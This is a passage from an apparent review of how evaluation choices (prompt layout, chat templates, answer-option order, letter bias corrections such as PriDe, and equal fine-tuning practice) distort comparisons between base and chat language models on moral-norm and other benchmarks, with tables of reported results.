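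Hua and colleagues make a good case for reading chat models' answers more carefully, but using a judge does not make base and chat models comparable. A judge can match "he should tell his friend" to "Own up", but it cannot find a choice in a reply that only adds a second quiz question. If the layout affects how often a base model answers at all, the judge's scores will also vary with the layout. Even with a perfect judge, the invented models from earlier would still be 31 points apart on written answers, because a third of the base model's replies contained no choice. Returning to probabilities for the base model alone would mean scoring the two models by different protocols.

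### Moral verdicts under different procedures

Misreading is also an unlikely explanation for many of the changes that van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had four chat models judge 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models gave their verdicts, such as that the narrator was at fault or that no one was, in a fixed format.

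Small edits to a story, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range that the models' verdicts vary across identical requests. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view and without the forum's jargon flipped 24.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then kept 100 stories the same and changed only the procedure. The usual prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. The alternatives asked for the explanation first, moved the instructions to the system message (a separate part of the chat input for standing instructions), or gave the story without any instructions. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. Its first column gives the percentage of stories whose verdicts differed across three identical requests.

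| | Identical requests | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 30 | 21 | 69 |

With 100 stories per model, each figure has a margin of error of up to about ten points, but GPT-4.1's 39% is still far above its 3.9%. Where the instructions go matters for comparisons with base models, because plain text has no system message. If a tester puts the instructions in the system message for the chat model and above the question for the base model, that difference alone can change the verdicts.

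The last column is less reliable because, without instructions, the models gave advice, which another language model had to turn into a verdict. Two human annotators agreed on only 66.1% of such replies, so some of the changes are probably classification errors. But the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, which suggests that the models also became more lenient when nobody asked them to judge.

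Four models that reason at length before answering had an overall flip rate of 19.4%, so their verdicts still depended on presentation. The study included no base models, and it analyzed whether verdicts changed, not whether they were right.

Averaging over several presentations makes a result depend less on any one of them. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers per scenario from each model, using three forms of the question, two orders of the actions and ten repetitions. They were measuring how morally relevant details, such as whether the hostages in a story are strangers or family, affected the answers. Most of these effects were between 5 and 15 percentage points, so a shift of that size from the form of the question could have hidden such an effect or been mistaken for one. However, averaging helps with a base model only if the model can follow most of the forms. Otherwise, the average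 still underestimates what it knows.

### A question that did not fit its answers

A mismatch between the prompt and the scored text can make a model look incapable of moral judgment. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models, which score replies during post-training. In the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, the model has to give a higher score to the more pleasant of two situations. Ghazaryan and Dönmez first presented each situation as an assistant's reply to the question of whether "the following situation" was pleasant, but a story about someone's day doesn't answer a yes-or-no question, even if the day was pleasant.

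They then changed the user's message to a request to describe a pleasant situation in the first person, which made either story a suitable reply. They did the same for commonsense morality, asking for a morally acceptable action and using pairs of nearly identical short stories. The percentages of pairs that the models ranked correctly on the standard test sets were:

| Reward model | Utilitarianism, question | Utilitarianism, request | Commonsense, question | Commonsense, request |
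|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49.7 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 97.6 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 58.5 | 73.1 | 54.0 | 95.9 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 41.7 | 69.3 | 39.4 | 99.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 54.4 | 76.8 | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 50.6 | 78.7 | 67.5 | 97.4 |

With the new message, accuracy on utilitarianism rose from 41.7–58.5% to 69.3–78.7%. On the commonsense pairs, INF-ORM-70B went from last, with a score below chance, to first, so it had been able to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable actions despite its low score. On long Reddit posts, however, the models remained close to chance with either message, so those posts may be difficult for some other reason.

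Whole-answer scoring carries the same risk, although reward models are not base–chat pairs. The score measures how well a text fits what comes before it, and a chat model may be more sensitive than its base model to whether that text is a proper reply.

### Running a chat model with and without its template

A chat template is also a layout, but post-training makes only the chat model familiar with it. For a base model and its chat version, each with and without the template, there are four possible scores. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, obtained three of them for eight pairs from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with up to 9 billion parameters. He asked the models about themselves, and another language model checked whether they denied having feelings or abilities and whether they claimed to feel something. Averages over the eight pairs, as percentages of replies:

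| | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies feelings or abilities | 12 | 36 | 53 |
| Claims to feel something | 5.5 | 15 | 1 |

Post-training raises the rate of denials by 24 points under plain text, and the template adds another 17. For claims of feeling, post-training raises the rate by 9.5 points under plain text, but the template then lowers it by 14. A tester who compared the base model on plain text with the chat model in its template would find a drop of 4.5 points and miss the increase from post-training.

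The experiment lacks the fourth score, for the base models with the template, so it cannot show whether the template would have had a similar effect before post-training. The prompts also concern self-description, not social norms. But chat models' replies to moral questions can contain similar disclaimers, so the template might affect how often they decline to judge.

The chat template does not reliably improve performance. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports a test of six models on 200 mathematics questions, in which each model received the same content, including one solved example, with and without the template. All six did worse with the template, usually much worse. *CaLLM* (2026) compares Gemma 3's own template with Alpaca, a plain-text instruction layout. On one collection of eight tasks, the average score was 0.21 with Gemma's template and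 0.31 with Alpaca. On a second collection, the averages were nearly equal, but Gemma's template helped on classification and multiple choice and hurt on longer writing. An average over mixed tasks can therefore hide an effect on the kind of question that norm benchmarks use.

An older experiment shows that a template can interact with other parts of the prompt. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports how well models found a piece of information in a long text. When the tester supplied the beginning of the answer, one chat model succeeded 99.3% of the time without its template and 84.7% with it. With the template but without that beginning, it succeeded 72.0% of the time. Comparing only the 99.3% and 72.0% figures would attribute the whole drop to the template, when part of it came from leaving out the beginning of the answer.

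Other results are more stable across formats. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) examines how well the preferences of Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ordering. The instruction-tuned models agreed better than their base models at every size, both with plain prompts and in a check with Qwen's chat template. The template greatly increased the strength of the preferences in two of the instruction-tuned models, so the apparent size of the training effect did depend on the format, at least when measured by preference strength.

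Some researchers prefer to leave the template out for all models. *LLM DNA* (2025) argues that this makes the comparison fairer because every model then receives the same kind of input. In its experiments, which predict whether two models are related, removing the template improved accuracy by 1–3%. But a chat model may behave more like its base model without the template, which would make their relationship easier to detect. In Maczan's pairs, the chat model's average internal state on plain text lay between the base model's state and the chat model's state with the template, and was closer to the base model's. The improvement in detecting related models is therefore weak evidence that plain text gives a better measure of what a chat model can do.

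Using plain text for both models shows how post-training changed the response to that input, but not how well the assistant performs in normal use. If both models get the chat template instead, a low score for the base model could reflect unfamiliar input.

### Solved examples instead of a template

Testers often give a base model a few-shot prompt instead of a chat template. The solved examples show where an answer begins, how long it should be and which words are allowed, so the model only has to continue the pattern. A single example raised the base Mistral-Small-24B's letter score on HellaSwag far above chance.

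On a norm benchmark, examples can also reveal what the answer key counts as wrong. Suppose the base model's first example describes someone who arrives ten minutes late to dinner, with the label "not wrong". The example shows that minor rudeness doesn't count as wrong on this test. A chat model that gets no examples lacks this information and will lose points if it applies a stricter standard. This gives the base model an advantage unrelated to training. Giving both models the same examples removes that advantage, but the tester still has to decide whether to put the examples inside the chat template.

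Base models can do very well with examples. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The base LLaMA3-70B solved 95.4% of the problems and its instruction-tuned version 91.5%. For Kimi-K2, a much larger model, the figures were 97.9% and 95.8%. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, which may favour base models, since post-training tends to make a model's attempts more alike. A large base model can therefore match its instruction-tuned version under favourable conditions, but the comparison does not isolate how much the examples contributed.

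Layout still matters when the prompt includes examples. When Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-70B with up to 320 layouts, scores on a quarter of the tasks differed by at least 29.2 points between the best and worst layouts with one example, and by at least 31.0 points with five. A few-shot prompt can show a base model how to answer, but the model's score may still depend on details such as whether a colon follows "Answer".

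## Reordering and relabelling the answer options

A model can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a bias towards the letter A, the first option or the word "no". Researchers can detect some of these biases by repeating a question with the options in different orders or under different letters. For some pairs of models, most of the apparent gain from post-training disappears when researchers average the results across the different orders.

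### Two models with the same judgment

Suppose that a norm test has two options per question, and that a base model and its chat version judge the content equally well. It is convenient to measure preferences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's. In both invented models, the content favours the right answer by *s* = 1, which on its own would give that answer a probability of 73%. Both models also favour the letter A, whatever it stands for, by an amount *b*, which is 2 in the base model and 0.5 in the chat model. Under option-letter scoring, the log-odds of A over B are then:

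*b* + *s* when A is the right answer  
*b* − *s* when B is the right answer

The base model scores A above B by 3 when A is the right answer and by 1 when B is, so it always picks A. For the chat model the differences are 1.5 and −0.5, so it always picks the right answer. If A is right for half of the questions, the base model's accuracy is 50% and the chat model's is 100%, although the content affects both models' scores equally.

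A tester can correct this by asking each question in both orders and averaging the probability of each answer. The base model gives the right answer a probability of 95% when it is at A and 27% when it is at B, an average of 61%. The chat model gives it 82% and 62%, an average of 72%. The right answer now has the higher average in both models, so both score 100%. This works however large *b* is, because each answer is at A exactly once.

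Without averaging, the base model's score depends entirely on where the right answers happen to be:

| Right answers at A | Base model | Chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 100 | +80 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| 80% | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| Any share, averaged over both orders | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Splitting the right answers evenly between A and B therefore does not solve the problem. It only ensures that a model that always picks A scores the same as one that guesses at random.

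The bias changes an answer only when *b* is larger than *s*. On an easy question with *s* = 3, the base model would answer correctly with the options in either order. Option bias should therefore matter most on contested questions, where a model has only a weak preference.

### Moving the right answers to one letter

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and a school science test. In one experiment, they moved every right answer on MMLU to a single letter. LLaMA-30B, a base model, scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with all the right answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 14 points higher than LLaMA-30B with the original order but 3 points lower with all the right answers at A.

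The experiment included a base model and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-40B and Falcon-40B-Instruct. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Right answers at | Original letters | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Difference | −0.3 | −8.0 | −6.3 | −9.1 | +21.2 |

The base model did best when the right answer was C and the tuned model did best when it was D, even though in the original order instruction tuning seems to have changed nothing. Real benchmarks don't put every right answer at D, but a mild imbalance is enough to affect the comparison. If 40% of the right answers were at D and 20% at each of the other letters, these figures imply a gain of about 4 points from instruction tuning.

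The second option is normally labelled B, so a preference for B could be a preference for the letter or for the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters, so that the options might be labelled B, D, A, C, and by removing the letters altogether. They measured bias as the standard deviation of four accuracy figures, one each for the questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the standard format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They conclude that a preference for particular letters is the main cause of the bias, while position bias is irregular and depends on the model and the task.

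The evidence from the open models is harder to interpret, because removing the letters forced Zheng and colleagues to score whole answers instead, and accuracy usually fell. For Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the measured bias on MMLU rose slightly. Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias didn't help either; the standard deviation was 6.1 points.

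### How PriDe estimates and removes letter bias

Averaging over every order is expensive, since four options have 24 possible orders. A cheaper method uses only the four rotations (1234, 2341, 3412, 4123), which put each option under each letter once. That still takes four times as much computation as asking once. Zheng and colleagues therefore developed PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation, which uses the rotations on a small sample of questions. It assumes that the probability of a letter is a product of two factors:

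P(letter) ∝ prior for the letter × preference for the option under it

The symbol ∝ means that the products still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The method then has four steps:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and run each one in all the rotations. The right answers aren't needed.
2. For each letter, average the log-probability over the rotations. Every option has been under that letter once, so the options' content adds the same amount to each letter's average. After exponentiating and rescaling, only the prior for the letters remains.
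3. Average these priors over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the highest result.

In the invented example, the base model's log-odds for A were 3 in one order and 1 in the other. Their average is 2, which equals *b*. Subtracting it leaves +1 when A is right and −1 when B is right, so the base model's corrected answers are right in both orders.

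PriDe works this well only if the preference for an option's content does not depend on the order of the options and the letter prior from the sample fits the other questions. Zheng and colleagues found that the prior transferred reasonably well between subjects, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

### Llama 2 after correction

The Llama 2 results show how much of an apparent training effect can come from option bias. The table lists the base model's accuracy before the arrow and the chat model's after it. Both models received the same plain prompts without solved examples, and PriDe used 5% of the questions to estimate the prior.

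| | Original order | PriDe | All rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 7B | 35.8 → 45.8 | 40.2 → 46.4 | 46.6 → 49.3 |
| MMLU, 13B | 50.8 → 52.1 | 51.8 → 53.5 | 54.7 → 55.4 |
| MMLU, 70B | 64.0 → 59.4 | 64.3 → 60.2 | 66.6 → 62.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, 7B | 31.9 → 56.5 | 41.5 → 59.5 | 56.0 → 64.8 |
| CommonsenseQA, 13B | 57.0 → 64.0 | 58.4 → 65.2 | 66.6 → 68.8 |
| CommonsenseQA, 70B | 70.9 → 74.6 | 71.6 → 74.8 | 75.5 → 76.6 |

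On CommonsenseQA, averaging over the rotations reduced the chat model's lead from 24.6 to 8.8 points at 7 billion parameters, from 7.0 to 2.2 at 13 billion and from 3.7 to 1.1 at 70 billion. When the prompt also included five solved examples, the 7-billion-parameter models were 0.3 points apart. A tester who used the original order and no examples would have attributed the full 24.6-point lead to an improvement in common sense from post-training.

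Either the base model or its chat version can have the stronger option bias. On MMLU, the standard deviation across letters was 23.0 points for the smallest base model and 13.5 for its chat version, but at 70 billion parameters it was 4.1 for the base model and 12.8 for the chat version. The 70-billion-parameter base model was about 4.5 points more accurate than its chat version with or without correction for option bias, so this bias does not explain its lead.

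PriDe left the smallest chat model 18.0 points ahead on CommonsenseQA, while averaging over rotations left it 8.8 points ahead. One possible reason is that a single prior doesn't fit every question. Another is that averaging over rotations also cancels some of the random variation between prompts. This would help a model with unstable answers even if it had no letter bias, so removing letter bias may not account for the whole reduction.

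### Surveys without right answers

Option bias is harder to notice in a survey of opinions, where there is no accuracy score that could look suspiciously low. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. They recorded the probability of each answer letter and defined A-bias for a question with *k* options as:

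A-bias = P(model picks A, averaged over all orders) − 1/*k*

A model whose answers don't depend on the labels has an A-bias of zero, and one that always picks A on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had substantial A-bias, especially those with at most a few billion parameters. The bias was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested base models with the label B replaced by I, a letter that starts English sentences even more often than A does. Small models then favoured I instead of A, which suggests that their preference for A came partly from continuing text instead of selecting an option. Replacing the usual labels with letters such as R, S and N reduced letter bias somewhat but increased position bias considerably. Changing the labels is therefore not a dependable substitute for averaging over answer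 orders.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all orders of the answer options, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question or the size of the model. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the census figures. Even for GPT-4, which came closest to the census, only 6 of the 25 answers were closer to the census figures. The main patterns also held for larger surveys of political and social attitudes, including the World Values Survey.

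This casts doubt on earlier base–chat comparisons that used one fixed order. The base model's apparent opinion may have been a preference for option A, and post-training may have changed that preference rather than an opinion. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback could shift models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this shift could be an artefact of ordering and labelling biases.

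However, a nearly uniform average does not prove that a base model has no preference between the answers. The invented models have the same preference for the right answer, yet their averages are 61% and 72%. If both options were defensible, a researcher might report this gap as an 11-point change in values. If the base model's preference for A were even stronger, its average would approach 50% regardless of its preference between the answers themselves. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids this problem. The base model's log-odds for the right answer are 3 and −1, and the chat model's are 1.5 and 0.5, so both average 1.

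The census questions also differ from norm questions because a model asked for an unspecified person's sex has no good reason to prefer either answer, whereas a story about a scratched bicycle gives it something to judge. The attitude surveys are closer to norm tests, but they have no right answers to show whether a base model can tell the options apart.

### Changing the order and wording of opinion questions

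*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared three sizes of Llama 2 with their chat versions on opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. The researchers changed the questions in ways known to influence people's answers, such as reversing the options or asking whether something should be forbidden instead of allowed. Each model answered every version 50 times, and the researchers repeated each request until the model gave a valid option letter.

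The table gives the average change in the relevant answers, with the base model's value before the arrow and the chat model's after it. Tjuatja and colleagues treat positive values as changes in the same direction as humans. The figures appear to be percentage points, since some are larger than 50, the number of answers per question.

| Change to the question | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an answer ("Wouldn't you agree…") | +1.9 → +1.1 | −11.9 → +1.9 | +7.3 → +11.1 |
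| Ask about forbidding instead of allowing | −60.4 → −7.1 | −55.1 → −7.3 | −42.2 → +4.0 |
| Reverse the options | +24.9 → −9.8 | +45.8 → −9.3 | +5.1 → −0.5 |
| Add "don't know" | +4.3 → −1.3 | +4.1 → −0.2 | +2.4 → +1.6 |
| Add or remove a middle option | +1.1 → +20.1 | −3.5 → +21.3 | +12.2 → +26.5 |

Reversing the options had opposite effects on the base and chat models at the two smaller sizes. The sign of these effects is hard to interpret because the published formula compares the count for the last option in the reversed question with the count for the first option in the original. But using only one order would still have mixed these effects into the estimate of how post-training changed the models' opinions.

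The largest values, for questions about forbidding, probably reflect a bias towards one of the answers. People are usually more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. The score is therefore the number of "no" answers to the question about allowing, minus the number of "yes" answers to the question about forbidding. But "yes" was option A in both versions, so a model that always chose A would score −100. A strong preference for A or "yes" would produce scores like the base models' −42 to −60. None of the chat models' scores in this row differed significantly from zero.

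Chat models were not more stable in general. Tjuatja and colleagues also tested the models with typing errors and scrambled letters, which people are known to tolerate. In the 29 comparisons where both the base and the chat model changed significantly, the chat model changed more in 23, and its changes were 81% larger on average.

### Separating stance, position, word and verdict

A model may keep choosing "A. Yes" because of a bias towards the letter, the first position, the word "yes" or agreement. Huang tried to separate such influences in the study that also counted refusals on moral dilemmas. *Stance* is the model's preference for one course of action over the other, however the question is put. *Position* is a bias towards the first or last answer. *Word* is a bias towards "yes" or "no" that remains when both answer orders are weighted equally. *Verdict* is a tendency to affirm whatever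 the question proposes, even when arbitrary labels replace "yes" and "no".

To measure the first three, Huang asked about each dilemma with the verbs "approve" and "oppose", and with "yes or no" and "no or yes". A model with a consistent stance says "yes" to one verb and "no" to the other. Let *d* be the probability of choosing a course of action when "yes" stands for it, minus the probability when "no" does. If *d*₁ is the value with "yes" printed first and *d*₂ the value with "no" first, then:

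position = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2  
word = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

With its thinking mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a *d*₁ of −0.91, close to the minimum of −1. This is the sum of a word component of −0.70, towards "no", and a position component of −0.21, towards the last answer. Reversing the printed order would therefore give a *d*₂ of −0.49, still towards "no". The estimate is less reliable than one would expect from the number of trials, because fewer than half of the planned sets of four prompts produced four readable answers.

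To measure the verdict component, Huang told models to answer, for example, "A" for yes or "B" for no, and varied the verb, which letter meant yes, and the order of the letters. Preferences for a letter or a position cancel out across the eight resulting prompts. The verdict component was only +0.04 for Sonnet 4.5, but +0.42 for GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning. Luna had looked almost unbiased on the yes–no questions, with a *d*₁ of −0.08 and a word component of −0.03.

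That +0.42 depends partly on the choice of verbs. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the verdict component fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the confidence intervals included zero. Luna may therefore have been responding to something about those two verbs rather than showing a general tendency to agree.

Reasoning before answering reduced some components more than others. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position component shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias towards a particular word persisted. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 model configurations still had at least one measurable bias. The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model rated the two courses of action nearly equally, and tended to disappear where it clearly preferred one, as in the invented example when *s* is larger than *b*.

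All the models are chat models, so the experiment cannot show whether post-training creates or reduces these biases. But it shows that option bias in moral judgments is not confined to models from the time of Llama 2.

### What reordering cannot correct

Many norm tests use the same two answers throughout, such as "acceptable" and "wrong". If a model prefers one of these words, reordering the options doesn't remove the preference. Suppose that a model has no preference between letters but favours the word "wrong" by *w* = 2, while the content favours the correct answer by *s* = 1. In both orders, the log-odds of the correct answer are 1 + 2 = 3 when it is "wrong" and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is "acceptable". The model therefore always answers "wrong", and averaging over orders changes nothing. PriDe doesn't help either, because there is no preference for A or B to correct. If the correct answer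 is "wrong" for 70% of the stories, the model scores 70% by giving the same answer to every story.

Reversing the question can cancel this bias. A tester can ask both whether the behaviour is acceptable and whether it is unacceptable, with "yes" and "no" as the answers, and average the support for each judgment. A bias towards "yes" then favours each judgment once. But the reversed question may be harder for a base model, since several of the base models Laubrock tested handled negated statements badly before post-training. A poor result could then reflect trouble with the word "unacceptable" instead of a weak grasp of the norm.

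Reordering also cannot recover knowledge that never affects the choice of letter. With five solved examples, the base model Falcon-7B scored 19.8% on CommonsenseQA when answering by letter, where guessing gives 20%. Averaging over the rotations raised this to 31.1%, but Zheng and colleagues got 42.2% by scoring whole answers.

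## Equal practice with the test, and base models that have seen instructions

Instead of reordering the test's options or changing its scoring rule, researchers can alter the models by giving each one the same practice before the test. During post-training, a chat model usually sees many questions followed by short answers, so part of its lead on a norm benchmark may come from familiarity with that kind of test. If so, the lead should shrink once both models have had the same practice.

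### Newer and older base models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this problem, mainly among base models, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data or choosing pretraining text for its effect on benchmark scores. This differs from contamination, where the test questions themselves get into the training data. For example, a model can practise multiple-choice questions without seeing any from MMLU.

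They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices late that year. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*

Here *r* is the accuracy of guessing, and *C* is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Below the threshold *c*, models only guess, and above it accuracy rises at the rate α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

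Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards the newer models had no significant lead. In a related analysis, the remaining difference was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The GSM8K estimate is too imprecise to exclude a lead of about six points, but that would be only a third of the original lead.

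The older models gained far more from the practice, and some had started at the level of guessing. The researchers also recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of older models on the practice data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. The lead disappeared after both groups had further practice.

The answer-format results are the most relevant to norm tests. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored HellaSwag by whole answers, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When they listed the options and scored by letter, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions removed this lead, although those questions were not meant to prepare models for HellaSwag. On MMLU, too, newer models had no significant lead under whole-answer scoring. They had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice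 questions without knowing more than older models trained with equal computation.

The same reasoning applies to a base model and its chat version if practice affects scores in a simple way. Write a model's score as *K* − *F*, where *K* is its score when fully used to the test and *F* is the number of points it loses through lack of practice. Then

chat score − base score = (*K*_chat − *K*_base) + (*F*_base − *F*_chat)

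Enough practice brings both *F* terms to zero, leaving the difference in *K*. With too little practice, some of the second bracket remains, which usually favors the chat model. The method also fails if practice changes *K*, either by teaching the model the subject or by damaging the model. Fine-tuning did damage Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several other models, lowering their accuracy, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to train them more gently.

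### Training each model before each test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models equal practice on 24 benchmarks, including Social IQa. Of the 61 models, 24 were instruction-tuned versions of base models in the same set. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions and chose the training settings by accuracy on a different set of questions. For instruction-tuned models, they tried training with and without the chat template and kept whichever worked better.

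They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models more consistently. Their measure is Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models on two benchmarks:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree. These are the average values of τ:

| | No practice | Five solved examples | After fine-tuning |
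|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Social IQa with the others | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

With no ties, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2. For Social IQa, this share rises from 80% to about 87%. Solved examples in the prompt produce about half of that improvement, so they partly substitute for fine-tuning.

The consistent rankings after fine-tuning seem to reflect differences that already existed after pretraining, rather than the same order being imposed on every benchmark by fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted recent text from Wikipedia and two other sites. For base models, the ranking by this measure *before* fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the agreement was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning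 makes a model worse at predicting general text while raising its benchmark scores.

Zhang and colleagues also combined each model's results after fine-tuning into one overall score that captures most of the variation between models. When the 61 models are ranked by this score, 18 of the 24 instruction-tuned models are within two places of their base model, and the base model ranks higher in 17 pairs. The main exception is Gemma-7B, which ranks 16 places above its instruction-tuned version. If post-training had made models generally more capable on these benchmarks, the instruction-tuned versions should have ranked higher more often.

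This result is only indirect evidence about norms. It is measured in ranking places rather than accuracy points, and Social IQa is only one of the 24 benchmarks. The fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, which may not have given every model full practice. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that instruction tuning adds a large, general ability that a base model cannot match after the same preparation.

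### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and fine-tuning results can depend heavily on the data used instead. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four collections supplied its 1,000 fine-tuning examples. Wang and Heckel therefore developed a form of practice that uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer.

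In the first stage, the model answers that question repeatedly, and training rewards correct replies. This mainly teaches the model the form of the task. In the second stage, the model answers each of the test's own questions 32 times. Training treats the most frequent answer as correct, even if it is wrong, and makes replies with that answer more probable. The model never receives the official answers to these questions.

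Wang and Heckel gave this practice to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models had received this practice, the lead almost disappeared.

They found a similar pattern in a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters and its fine-tuned version, Oat-Zero-3B. The percentages of correct answers were:

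| | Base, published | Oat-Zero, published | Base, after practice | Oat-Zero, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.6 | 50.0 | 40.5 | 46.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 12.5 |

The lead on MATH500 shrank from 49.4 to 5.8 points. The published scores may come from different prompts and length limits, so part of the change could be due to how the models were tested. Oat-Zero's lower score after practice accounts for 3.7 points of the reduction. The other 39.9 come from the base model's rise from almost zero, which suggests that the original comparison greatly underestimated that model.

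Models that had learned from the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead after equal practice. This makes it more informative that the other leads disappeared, because a method that equalised all models would show nothing about any of them.

Part of the effect may come from sharpening rather than from learning the test's format, because training on the majority answer concentrates probability on the answer a model already prefers. In the earlier invented example of sharpening, such training would close the 21-point gap in sampled answers. A tester interested in what the models would choose has good reason to remove that gap, but it isn't caused by unfamiliarity with the test.

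The method is attractive for norm benchmarks because one labelled question can teach a model very few norms. But the majority vote can also strengthen a bias. On a test of clinical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage for one small Qwen model, which then answered appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies and scored 25%. A model biased towards the word "wrong" could similarly learn to give that verdict on every action in a norm test. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits verdicts better than open-ended moral advice.

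Practising on a test's own questions, even without the answers, could give models an unfair advantage on those questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was almost as high on the unseen half, so the models had not merely become better at the questions they had practised.

### Instruction-tuned models and their base models with examples

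Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, asked whether a base model's results with solved examples predict how well it will do after instruction tuning. They did not try to equalise practice. Their comparison covers 90 models that they instruction-tuned themselves from Llama 2 and Mistral base models, so they knew which tasks the tuning had included.

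The instruction data came from 37 existing language tasks, rewritten as requests. The researchers tested the models on some tasks that were in this data and some that were not. The base models received solved examples from each task's training set, while the tuned models received only the request. Without examples, the base version of Llama 2 13B, the main model in the study, scored close to chance.

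In another experiment, they trained models to write their own examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. This helped separate two possible benefits of instruction tuning, understanding a request and being able to carry it out.

The tuned models' performance correlated significantly with that of the base models given examples, though it also depended on the tasks in the instruction data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what an instruction-tuned model can do, much as it limits the base model. On this view, instruction tuning largely removes the need for examples.

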